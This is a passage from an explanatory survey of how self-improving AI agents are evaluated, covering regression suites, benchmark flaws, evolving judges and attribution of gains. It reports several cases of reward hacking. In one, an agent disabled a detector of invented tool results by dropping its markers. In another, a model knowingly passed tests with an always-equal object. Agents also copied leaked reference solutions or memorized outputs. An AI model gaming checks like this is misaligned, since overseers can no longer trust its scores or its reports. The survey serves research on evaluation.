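The researchers counted 86% of tasks as covered because they resembled a task in the suite. The proof uses a stricter definition, under which a task is covered only if passing the suite guarantees that the task still works, so covered tasks would never get worse. In the experiment, a covered task got worse after 4.0% of accepted updates, compared with 18% for an uncovered one. The suite clearly helped, but there were many more covered tasks, so they still accounted for 58% of all erosion.

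Coverage also changes over time. A suite that never changed covered only 71% of old tasks, because the agent began to use its skills in new ways. Rewriting the tests every 50 rounds raised this to 86%, but some old tests were lost, and by the end the suite covered 78% of the kinds of behavior it had protected at the start. Keeping critical tests permanently raised the 78% to 91%.

Rewriting can also hide regressions, because the system discards any new test that the current version of the skill fails, on the assumption that the current version is right. If that version already contains a regression, the discarded test may be the one that would have revealed it.

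A gap in test coverage affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April 2026. Its developers had added an instruction to its prompt that limited the length of its messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had shown no regressions on the evaluations they ran. After users complained about quality, the developers ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. They removed the instruction four days after releasing it. A self-modifying agent could easily propose the same change, and it would pass a narrow suite.

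### Changes that interact

Two changes can each pass their tests but cause a fault together. Suppose one skill handles refunds and another handles exchanges. One update narrows the conditions for using the refund skill, and a separate update broadens the conditions for using the exchange skill. Each skill still works when tested alone, but some refund requests now go to the exchange skill.

Yi and colleagues studied 180 cases in which the system edited two skills that shared a piece of code. When each skill had to pass only its own suite, the edits broke one skill in 19.9% of cases and both in 8.9%. Adding a test of the shared code after both edits reduced these figures to 15.3% and 3.1%. This test caught 71% of the faults that the separate suites had missed, but only 52% when the system edited five skills together. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of skills,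 and a suite can test only a few of them.

New skills can cause similar trouble, since one might take over requests that an older skill handled better. Self-Regression-Test accepts new skills without tests because they have no history to build tests from. These skills made up 18% of proposals.

Small effects can also add up over many changes. In one of the *Self-Healing Harness* runs, the agent's advantage over an unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The program had approved every rule individually. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have had trouble finding the relevant ones among so many.

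The system's safeguard against this replayed stored sessions with all the active rules and looked for any drop of 0.05 or more. It could not detect a smaller decline spread over many tasks, and it checked only sessions that had once triggered an alarm. Comparing the system with a much older version on a broad set of tasks would have a better chance of finding a slow decline. Removing rules one at a time could then help find the cause. Similarly, Anthropic now tests the effect of each line of the prompt, a practice it adopted after the Claude Code incident, in which the new instruction did damage in combination with other prompt changes.

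### Tests that preserve old mistakes

A suite built from past behavior treats that behavior as correct. If an agent has always converted a currency at the wrong rate and nobody noticed, a test may require the wrong total, and an update that corrects the rate will then fail that test.

To measure this, Yi and colleagues recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as if they were correct and then proposed the right fixes. The suites blocked 31% of the fixes. In 9% of cases, the repair loop changed the fix back to the faulty behavior.

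To address this, the researchers retire an outcome check when a candidate contradicts it but matches the known correct answer. This reduced the share of fixes that the suite blocked to 8%, while the share of harmful edits that it missed rose only from 11% to 12%. But when a task has no known correct answer, or the answer key is wrong, the suite can't show whether a change is a correction or a regression, and someone has to decide which behavior to keep.

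## Changes that pass the tests without being better

A candidate can pass every regression test, beat the incumbent on the selection set and still be no better. Sometimes the cause is luck, which matters less as the number of tests grows. Three other causes remain however many tests a developer runs:

- *The candidate exploits the test.* It gets the grader to give a high score to work that it hasn't done. The gain disappears when someone grades the same work properly.
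- *The candidate fits accidents of the test set.* It relies on a pattern in the tasks that has nothing to do with the skill they should measure. In a badly made quiz, for example, the longest answer might usually be the right one. The gain disappears on tasks without the pattern.
- *The candidate spends more compute.* It makes more attempts at each task, or writes at greater length. The agent does get more answers right, but the incumbent might have done as well with the same budget.

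An acceptance rule uses only scores, and a change that exploits the tests gets the same score whether the proposer planned the trick, mistook it for a proper fix or found it by accident. Test exploitation therefore doesn't require the intention to deceive suggested by the word "cheating", which people often use for it. Even a search that edited code at random would gradually accumulate tricks if they scored well. Accidental patterns, such as a rule to pick the longest answer, can also survive selection although nobody knows why they work.

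Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, recorded a model using the same trick both with and without intent. They trained the weights of coding models, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and left three known holes in the tests. One hole let a program return a special object that counts as equal to anything, so it would match any right answer. At step 40 of training, a model used this trick on a sorting problem and treated its solution as correct. At step 140 it used the trick again, but wrote in its reasoning that the program didn't solve the problem. Both programs passed the tests. Over the run, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

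Knowing whether a model is aware that it is cheating doesn't help to decide whether a change improved the agent, but it matters for other decisions, such as how far to trust the model with new work.

### Defeating the check

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear example in a run that changed only the agent's code. The underlying model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of running the tool, so its log could show passing results for tests that had never run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The harness put markers in the log whenever a tool ran, and a detector searched for those markers in the model's text, where they would indicate an invented call. Each new version got a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks.

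One version scored 1.67 by making real progress towards not inventing results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector relied on, although it still invented results. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring version would have chosen the second over the first.

The instructions had told the agent to leave the markers alone, and the researchers had hidden the detector's code from it. Hiding the code helped, since they saw more of this behavior when the agent could read it. But the detector still relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, so a change to that code could disable the detector. The researchers discovered this behavior by reading the changes.

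A search can also throw away honest work it has already found. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write whole programs, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents stayed the same, and the search selected among versions of the program. On one task, an agent wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the tests it could see and 43% of a hidden set. The same search also produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs of the visible test programs. The search selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

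Agents can also find answers that the benchmark's makers left accessible. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes how its model's score suddenly jumped on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but not on other benchmarks. The agent had found the reference solutions in the version history of the projects it was working on. Deleting that history was easy, but Poolside then found other tricks, some of which it couldn't prevent by fixing the benchmark.

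Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested the effect of such leaks by rerunning SWE-Bench Pro in a stricter setup. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point, the newer Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points, and Composer 2.5's by 20.7. Much of a newer model's apparent improvement over an older one can therefore come from being better at finding leaked answers. The stricter setup may also hinder legitimate work, so the drop is only a rough measure of exploitation.

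### Visible gains and real gains

In an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), the researchers behind SpecBench measured how often an improvement on visible tests carries over to realistic use. Despite the title, the agents edited the code for a task and not their own code or weights. They had 100 steps to improve it and saw only a visible score. The researchers also measured a hidden score, on two benchmarks:

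- The 43 tasks from KernelBench involve speeding up a component of a neural network on a graphics processor. The visible score was the component's speed when run alone. The hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it.
- The 10 tasks from ALE-Bench are optimization problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score used a few test cases and the hidden score used the full set.

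The study counts a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking.

The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent, and it covers very different cases. An agent can speed up a component by removing a calculation that training needs, which breaks the model. It can also write a component that is faster on its own but doesn't speed up training because of how it interacts with everything else. The 73.8% is therefore how often the visible score was misleading, whether or not the agent cheated, and a developer needs to know that rate when choosing an acceptance rule.

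Longer searches made the visible score less informative. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. The paper's abstract presents these figures as rates of reward hacking, but its results section defines them as the difference between the two shares.

The researchers also tried self-critique, in which the model reviewed the history of edits and scores at certain points and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it decided that it was, later prompts included a warning. The table gives the share of results that counted as reward hacking, averaged over three models.

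| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't. This is hard to explain, so the result may be partly luck. Reviewing every new best score did the most harm on ALE-Bench, although it seems a more sensible rule. In every version, the search selected by the visible score, so ignoring a warning could still be rewarded.

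Zhao and colleagues found in SpecBench that outright tricks like the table of answers were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests, which checked each type of query by itself, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined them. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size was only a rough predictor.

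They call this whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than building them separately, and an honest programmer could fail for that reason alone. When they made tests of combined features visible, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent evidently could do the work but had lacked an incentive. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

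### Harness-Delta Attribution

A score on hidden tests can show that part of a gain is missing there, but not where the rest of the gain came from. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a gain into overfitting, extra compute and a remainder that may be a general improvement. Its "overfitting" category includes both exploiting the test and fitting chance features of the test set. The method applies to systems that change prompts, skills or code around a model with fixed weights.

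Let H₀ be the starting harness, H₁ the evolved one, and S(H) the score of a harness on the selection set. The method adds two control versions:

- H_scale is the starting harness with as much compute as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness calls the model ten times per task, the starting harness might get ten attempts and a majority vote.
- H_neutral is the evolved harness with every detected shortcut switched off and everything else left in place.

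An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and builds both controls, and a person checks them. The three components are

overfitting: O = S(H₁) − S(H_neutral)

extra compute: T = S(H_scale) − S(H₀)

remainder: G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale)

They always add up to the full gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀), because the control scores cancel out.

For one small Qwen model, the evolved harness raised the SWE-bench score by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 tasks. One of its rules warned the model when a fix added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful fixes in the selection set were short. Switching this rule off lost three tasks, but the rule could do harm on a project that needs a long fix. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and giving the starting harness a third attempt at each task, instead of two, gained three tasks. The remaining seven of the 13 tasks, or 54% of the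 gain, came from changes such as telling the model when an edit had failed to alter the file, which should be useful on any project.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, and found a statistically significant gain in 21. In those 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute explained 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. The two together explained more than half of the gain in 14 cases.

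These averages combine benchmarks with very different results, so the next table averages the published results for each one. LiveMath consists of multiple-choice math questions, and CREATE tasks require many varied associations between ideas.

| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
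| SWE-bench | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% figure is high mainly because 13 of the 21 cases come from two benchmarks with patterns that are easy to exploit. On CREATE, where more good answers mean a higher score, one evolved harness called its model 20 times per item. With the same budget, the starting harness recovered about half of the gain, and with another model it did better than the evolved harness.

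On SWE-bench, most of the gain remained after both controls. This remainder is an upper limit on the real improvement, because it also includes luck and any shortcuts the reviewers missed. For two models, the whole SWE-bench gain remained, yet their evolved harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

### A perfect score without calling the model

ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent finds and uses household objects, for example by heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, one of the optimizers compared earlier, used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the harness of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. The Qwen model's success rate on the 50 games in the selection set rose from 0% to 100%.

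The new harness never called the Qwen model. It had become a 503-line program with a table showing where the game usually puts 47 kinds of object, text patterns for recognizing the type of task, and a fixed procedure for each type. To cool something, for instance, it took the object to the fridge.

Ding and colleagues then ran the program on 120 held-out games, having kept some types of task and one type of room out of the selection set. The program still succeeded in 93.3% of the games, which would normally be excellent evidence of a general improvement.

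It succeeded because every game comes from the same simulator, with the same object names, commands and rules. Held-out games can reveal that a harness has memorized particular games, but not that it depends on features all the games share. Holding back types of task didn't help either. No game in the selection set involved cooling, yet the program had a recipe for cooling. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 already knew this well-known benchmark and wrote its knowledge into the code.

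Whether the new version is better depends on what the developer wants. For someone who only needs to play ALFWorld, it works very well and costs almost nothing to run. But if the score is supposed to show that an agent can plan its way around an unfamiliar house, the result is worthless, because a request in slightly different words might not match any of the text patterns. Harness-Delta Attribution takes the second view and counts the entire gain as overfitting. A reviewer has to know the purpose of a test before deciding what counts as a shortcut.

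LiveMath contains a simpler flaw. In 21 of the 35 questions in the selection set, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and the option stating this is always the right answer. All three evolution methods in the study found this pattern and encoded it as code, as a written skill and as a line in a prompt. The held-out set has the same flaw in 53 of its 124 questions. One evolved harness answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), a gap that its overall score of about 60% does not show.

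A developer who suspects such a pattern can score the tasks that contain it separately from those that don't, as Ding and colleagues did. The best protection against an unknown pattern is a second test set that other people built in a different way. Counting model calls also takes very little effort and would have exposed the ALFWorld program immediately.

Ordinary held-out tasks are still useful. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the selection-set gain in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in eight. Using a separate validation score to choose the final harness is less dependable, since it improved the held-out result in ten of 16 cases and made it worse in six.

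### Keeping the final test out of reach

#### HarnessOpt-Bench

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five frontier models can improve another model's harness. The optimizing model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it can edit the harness but not the grader. It sees detailed logs from development tasks but only average scores from a validation set. The final test tasks are not in the sandbox. These restrictions hold even if the optimizer ignores its instructions, whereas only an instruction protected the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

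In 115 of the 162 runs that had a validation score (71%), the final harness scored lower on the test than the best validation score seen during the search. Ursekar and colleagues say they can't tell whether selection caused this or the test tasks were harder. Picking the highest of several noisy scores would produce the same result without any exploitation (the winner's curse), so the 115 runs are not a count of gamed tests, but they do show that the best validation score usually overestimates the test score.

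The final score also includes any gain from extra compute. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was improving an agent that answers questions about a collection of documents. Three successive changes only raised the number of parallel attempts, from three to six. An earlier change had added a "cheat sheet" about tables in the documents. A sealed test can't distinguish such changes from better design, so it doesn't replace the two controls of Harness-Delta Attribution.

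Much of the measured improvement also reflects weak starting points. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general assistants, the optimizers closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from a harness that didn't work, but only 2% when they started from a capable research agent. A self-modifying system that has been running for some time is more like the second case. Ursekar and colleagues also warn that repeated feedback from fixed validation tasks can still reward strategies that suit only those tasks.

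#### RSI Bench

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) applies a sealed test to AI research. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to making models run more efficiently. Each task has a working baseline and a theoretical best score. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71%.

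The agent can check its work against a validation script any number of times. When it finishes, only its submission is moved to a clean environment, where a hidden test scores it. Before a task enters the benchmark, other agents try to break its grader, and the developers fix any flaws those agents find. The grader must mark a submission that changes nothing as invalid.

The best of the 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI systems can't yet improve themselves recursively, and list shortcuts among the agents' common failures.

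The score of 29.7% is measured against a theoretical best that is sometimes out of reach, so it isn't the share of what is possible that the agents achieved. No human score is available for comparison. Each model ran in a single harness, with three attempts per task and at most 12 hours on one high-end processor or the equivalent, so more time or a better harness might change the results. The tasks stop after one submission, so they test skills that a self-improving system would need, but not whether its improvements build on each other. Even so, progress is fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, scored 24.9%.

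#### A loop that hacked less as it improved

A self-improvement loop can avoid ending up with worse habits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code while the models stay fixed. Every version gets the same dollar budget per task, so gains can't come from extra spending. The agent has access to public scores while it works, but the loop keeps a new version only if it does better on private data.

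In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent outperformed the first on all four benchmarks that weren't used for selection. One required improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that the selection tasks didn't include. The agent also matched or beat a product that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years.

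Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking with the KernelBench method described earlier, using 38 pairs, each made up of a component and a model to train. The rate fell from 55% (21 pairs) for the first agent to 32% (12 pairs) for the last, which is encouraging but could be partly due to chance. The hand-built product's rate was 39%, only three pairs more than the last agent's. One possible cause of the fall is that the system added a reminder to its own prompts that private data would decide the score.

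One of the agent's edits altered the evaluation. The scoring script for one task crashed on all of its test cases if any single case failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired a broken test when it might have exploited it. That is fair, but it also means that a candidate's code could affect its own evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised a score by interfering with a check, and this agent may have done the same. Somebody had to read the code to learn that the repair made this agent's score more accurate, while the missing markers made the Darwin Gödel Machine's score false.

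### When the test itself is wrong

Tests can also give the wrong result on honest work, either because they are too weak and pass an incomplete fix or because they are too strict and fail a fix that works.

SWE-bench grades each fix with tests that a project's developers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the human-checked subset that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. The auditors picked the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults:

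- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation". A correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

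This audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so it was likely to find strict tests and could provide little evidence about weak ones.

Strict tests can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its reasoning. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Memorization distorts a comparison between two harnesses less when they use the same model, because both can draw on the same memorized material. It can distort a comparison between old and new weights more, because training may have added the answers.

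OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Part of the difference is in how often each review marked weak tests as the main problem: 9.4% of tasks for the engineers and 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

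Models had by then reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so at least ten points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Some of those solutions may be good, but the score can't show which.

Even a very large test suite can miss a whole type of fault. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a C compiler that passed an entire industry suite of over 900 programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's hidden tests on the compiler, it passed 83.3% of them, mainly because it accepted faulty programs it should have rejected. The industry suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test for this.

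Overly strict tests and weak tests affect an acceptance rule differently. A test so strict that it checks an unstated requirement wastes money if neither version passes, but it doesn't affect the comparison. It does harm when one version happens to guess the requirement. A weak test is more dangerous in a long search, because any candidate that learns to do less work can pass it, and the rule will count that as a success. Human reviewers find further problems in code that passes sound tests.

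## Tests and judges that the system generates for itself

Self-generated adversarial evaluation, in which the improving system looks for its own faults, takes three main forms:

- *Writing test cases.* A system that writes programs also writes inputs and expected outputs that might break them.
- *Playing earlier versions.* Each new version has to beat the versions that came before it.
- *Evolving a judge.* The system improves a reviewer or grader alongside the agent whose work it marks.

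In all three, the test changes while the search is running.

### The argument for a moving test

The case for letting the test change has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A search that keeps whatever scores higher will eventually score as high as a fixed test allows. The test is then *saturated*.
2. A saturated test gives the best candidates the same score, so it can't rank them.
3. A search that can't rank its candidates can't reliably improve on them.
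4. So the test has to get harder as the agent improves.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports saturation in an experiment where one agent wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. The papers were not necessarily good, because the reviewer agreed with real conference decisions on only 78% of human-written papers, where guessing would give 50%. The writer could probably still improve, but this reviewer could no longer detect any improvement.

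The second premise follows from the earlier point that only discordant tasks give evidence about which version is better. But a task that every candidate fails is as uninformative as one that every candidate passes, so a search needs tasks that some candidates pass and others fail. Making a test harder only sometimes produces such tasks.

The argument also doesn't show that the system should write the new test itself. In another experiment by Iacob and colleagues, a search evolved agents that write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The search added obstacles after 20 evaluations and larger ones after 50, on a schedule set by people. The final agents also wrote better rewards for jumping, which the search had never tested. The advantage of self-generated tests is practical, since a system can write them faster than people can and aim them at its current weaknesses.

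The main objection is that scores from different times are no longer comparable. In the paper-writing experiment, a version with evolving reviewers ended with a 90% acceptance rate, compared with 100% under the fixed reviewer. Different reviewers judged the two sets of papers, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the papers were worse. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge in a plain-language account of their work that "improvement" stops meaning anything if the target can change freely.

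One partial solution is to keep part of the evaluation fixed. *Elmes* (2026), a system that evolves both educational questions and the criteria for scoring the answers, stores a small set of answers after the first round and rescores them with each later version of the criteria. Since the answers stay the same, a large change in their scores must come from the criteria. This shows that the scoring standard has changed, but not which version is better.

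### Digital Red Queen: a growing set of opponents

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep evolving just to hold their place, because their competitors evolve too. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied the idea in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and edited the warriors. The model and its harness stayed the same, so this was not self-modification, but a self-modifying system could select its own versions in the same way:

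1. Start with one warrior.
2. Have the model produce many variants, and run each in battles that include all the champions so far. At every moment the surviving programs share the points equally, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others.
3. Add the best variant to the list of champions, leave the older ones unchanged, and start the next round.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues also evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one of the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but a single program beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The search could find a program that beat or tied almost any fixed opponent, but most of these programs didn't generalize to other opponents.

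Kumar and colleagues then ran the version with changing opponents from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in selection. The average share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds. One champion, which they picked as a good example rather than a typical one, reached 84.5%. The average also rose when each round used only the latest champion as the opponent, so a changing opponent was enough to make the warriors more general, even without a growing list of opponents.

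This experiment is unusually clean. The simulator decides who wins, so an opponent can't have a wrong answer key. The human-written warriors are a fixed outside test, so the rise can't come from opponents getting weaker. Few agents work under such conditions, and even here the researchers had to patch the simulator because some model-written programs exploited it, for example by producing extremely large numbers.

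Progress also slows as the list grows. The second champion doubles the number of opponents, but the hundredth adds only about 1%, so each new round changes the test less than the one before.

### CURE: one model writes the code and the tests

A test case for a program consists of an input and the expected output. Writing one is often easier than writing the program, since it requires the right answer for only one input. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CURE, trains the weights of one model to write both programs and test cases.

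For each programming problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests, and CURE runs every solution on every test. It also runs the solutions on some known tests that come with the problem. A solution's reward is the number of known tests it passes, so the model can't earn coding rewards by writing easy tests for itself. CURE treats a solution as correct if it passes all the known tests, and rewards each generated test as follows:

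- If every correct solution passes the test, the reward is the number of incorrect solutions that fail it.
- If any correct solution fails the test, the reward is minus the number of incorrect solutions that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 solutions are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 incorrect ones earns 7. A test that accepts every solution earns 0. A test with a wrong expected output that rejects the correct solutions but accepts 3 incorrect ones earns −3.

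The reward comes from an analysis of when a set of imperfect tests can pick out a correct solution. Let

- p be the chance that a generated test is correct
- a be the chance that an incorrect solution passes a correct test
- b be the chance that an incorrect solution passes an incorrect test

The analysis assumes that a correct solution passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. Its average lead over an incorrect solution, per test, is then

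μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, the chance of ranking the correct solution higher approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. With p = 0.4, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, μ is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. But if only 10% of the tests are correct, μ is 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03, and adding tests makes the correct solution less likely to rank higher. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the system's tests are correct.

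The next table shows the results in percent, averaged over five benchmarks. In the last column, the model wrote 16 solutions and 16 tests, then submitted the solution that passed the most tests.

| Model | Correct tests | Correct code, one attempt | Correct code, chosen by its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
| After CURE | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
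| After CURE | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |

The tests improved far more than the code, and the better tests then helped the model choose among its own attempts. The method needs the known tests, which keep both rewards tied to something the model didn't write, but Wang, Yang and colleagues describe it as needing no ground-truth code (reference solutions).

In a further experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote the tests used to reward a 14-billion-parameter model during training. The gains were similar to those from training on known tests. This setup is closer to a system that relies on its own tests, but the test writer had itself been trained using known tests, and the run lasted only 150 steps.

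### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: judges that evolve with the agents

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in October, evolves a judge for work that has no test cases to run, such as papers and proofs. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each entry in its archive contains three kinds of agent: one that does the task, one that evaluates the result, and one that edits the code and prompts of all three. The weights of the underlying models stay fixed.

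The system ties its evaluators to an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have marked. The search then works like this:

1. Freeze the current evaluator. The period until its replacement is an *epoch*.
2. Within the epoch, create and test new agents as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. The frozen evaluator scores their work, alongside ordinary tests if there are any. Meanwhile, test the newly evolved evaluators on the anchor.
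3. Stop at checkpoints whose spacing doubles, for example after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 evaluations.
4. At each checkpoint, compare the incumbent evaluator with its challengers on the anchor, and promote the best. If there is a tie, keep the incumbent.
5. After a replacement, erase every score that the old evaluator gave, keep the results that didn't depend on it, and recompute the rankings.

Step 4 compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability given the results so far. An evaluator that judged 9 of 10 examples correctly scores about 0.64, so it loses to one that judged 80 of 100 correctly, which scores about 0.73. This prevents a challenger from taking over after a short lucky run.

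Freezing the evaluator within an epoch holds all the candidates to the same standard, as freezing a regression suite does while a system repairs a change. Erasing the old scores when the evaluator is replaced lets the new one influence the ranking of agents. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, the ranking barely changed after a replacement (the correlation stayed at 0.90 or above). But erasing scores adds a lot of work, because records have to be reprocessed. The number of records to reprocess could grow with the square of the budget if checkpoints are evenly spaced, but is at most twice the budget if the intervals between them double.

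This partly answers the objection about comparability. Scores within an epoch are comparable, and evaluators from different epochs can be compared on the anchor, but the agents' own scores from different epochs still can't be. The anchor also measures only how well an evaluator judges examples like its own, which may be quite different from what the agents later produce.

#### What improved, and who judged it

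The baseline in the next table, HGM-H, combines the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method with the editable improver from *Hyperagents*, and HGM-H's evaluator never changes. The last row comes from a smaller experiment with a different model, in which the baseline's grader could evolve but never replaced the grader guiding the search.

| Agent | Who or what judged it | Red Queen | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
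| Coder, DeepSWE | Tests on 28 held-out tasks | 82.1% passed | 75.0% passed |
| Coder, Polyglot | Tests on 166 held-out tasks | 71.7% passed | 69.9% passed |
| Paper writer | Four AI reviewers, 100 papers | 38.8% accepted | 21.8% accepted |
| Prover | Three AI graders, 20 problems | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 |
| Proof grader | Human marks on 548 proofs | 67.3% exact agreement | 65.7% exact agreement |

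On DeepSWE, 82.1% is 23 tasks solved and 75.0% is 21, so the lead is two tasks. When the same coders ran with more reasoning effort, the lead was two tasks at medium effort and one at high. On Polyglot, the lead is three tasks. All of these differences favor the evolving judge, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that the judge caused the DeepSWE gain. Its anchor was a set of paired model-written patches, one that passed the project's tests and one that failed. The failing patches were hard to spot because they passed 91% of the tests on average. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches that the search produced, so their verdicts were of little use. The search created its winning coder while these reviewers were in place. The last reviewer was stricter and may have influenced the final choice, but it accepted only 35% of passing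 patches, compared with 21% of failing ones. The gain might have come more from edits to the coder's own instructions, such as permission to add new regression tests.

The proof grader has the best outside evidence. It began with a one-line instruction and evolved its own rubric. Under that rubric, it lists the steps a proof needs, checks whether the text proves each one, and awards 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A later edit added credit for valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. On 100 held-out proofs with human marks, the grader was more accurate than the baseline's, and finding it took about a third as many tokens. In the smaller experiment in the table, its lead over the baseline was 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure.

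Only AI agents judged the papers and the provers' proofs. The writer's acceptance rate was 1.78 times the baseline's at a similar search cost, and a writer from later in the search reached 1.86 times. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same run as the writers, but the ratios are still about 1.6 and 1.7 without that reviewer. However, the writers and all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, so they may share its weaknesses.

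Whether the prover outscores a hand-designed proof-writing system depends on the judge. With the grader that evolved in the same run as the prover, the prover scores 4.33 points and the hand-designed system 4.07. Without that grader, the prover scores 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

### *Who Grades the Grader?*: ten trusted examples

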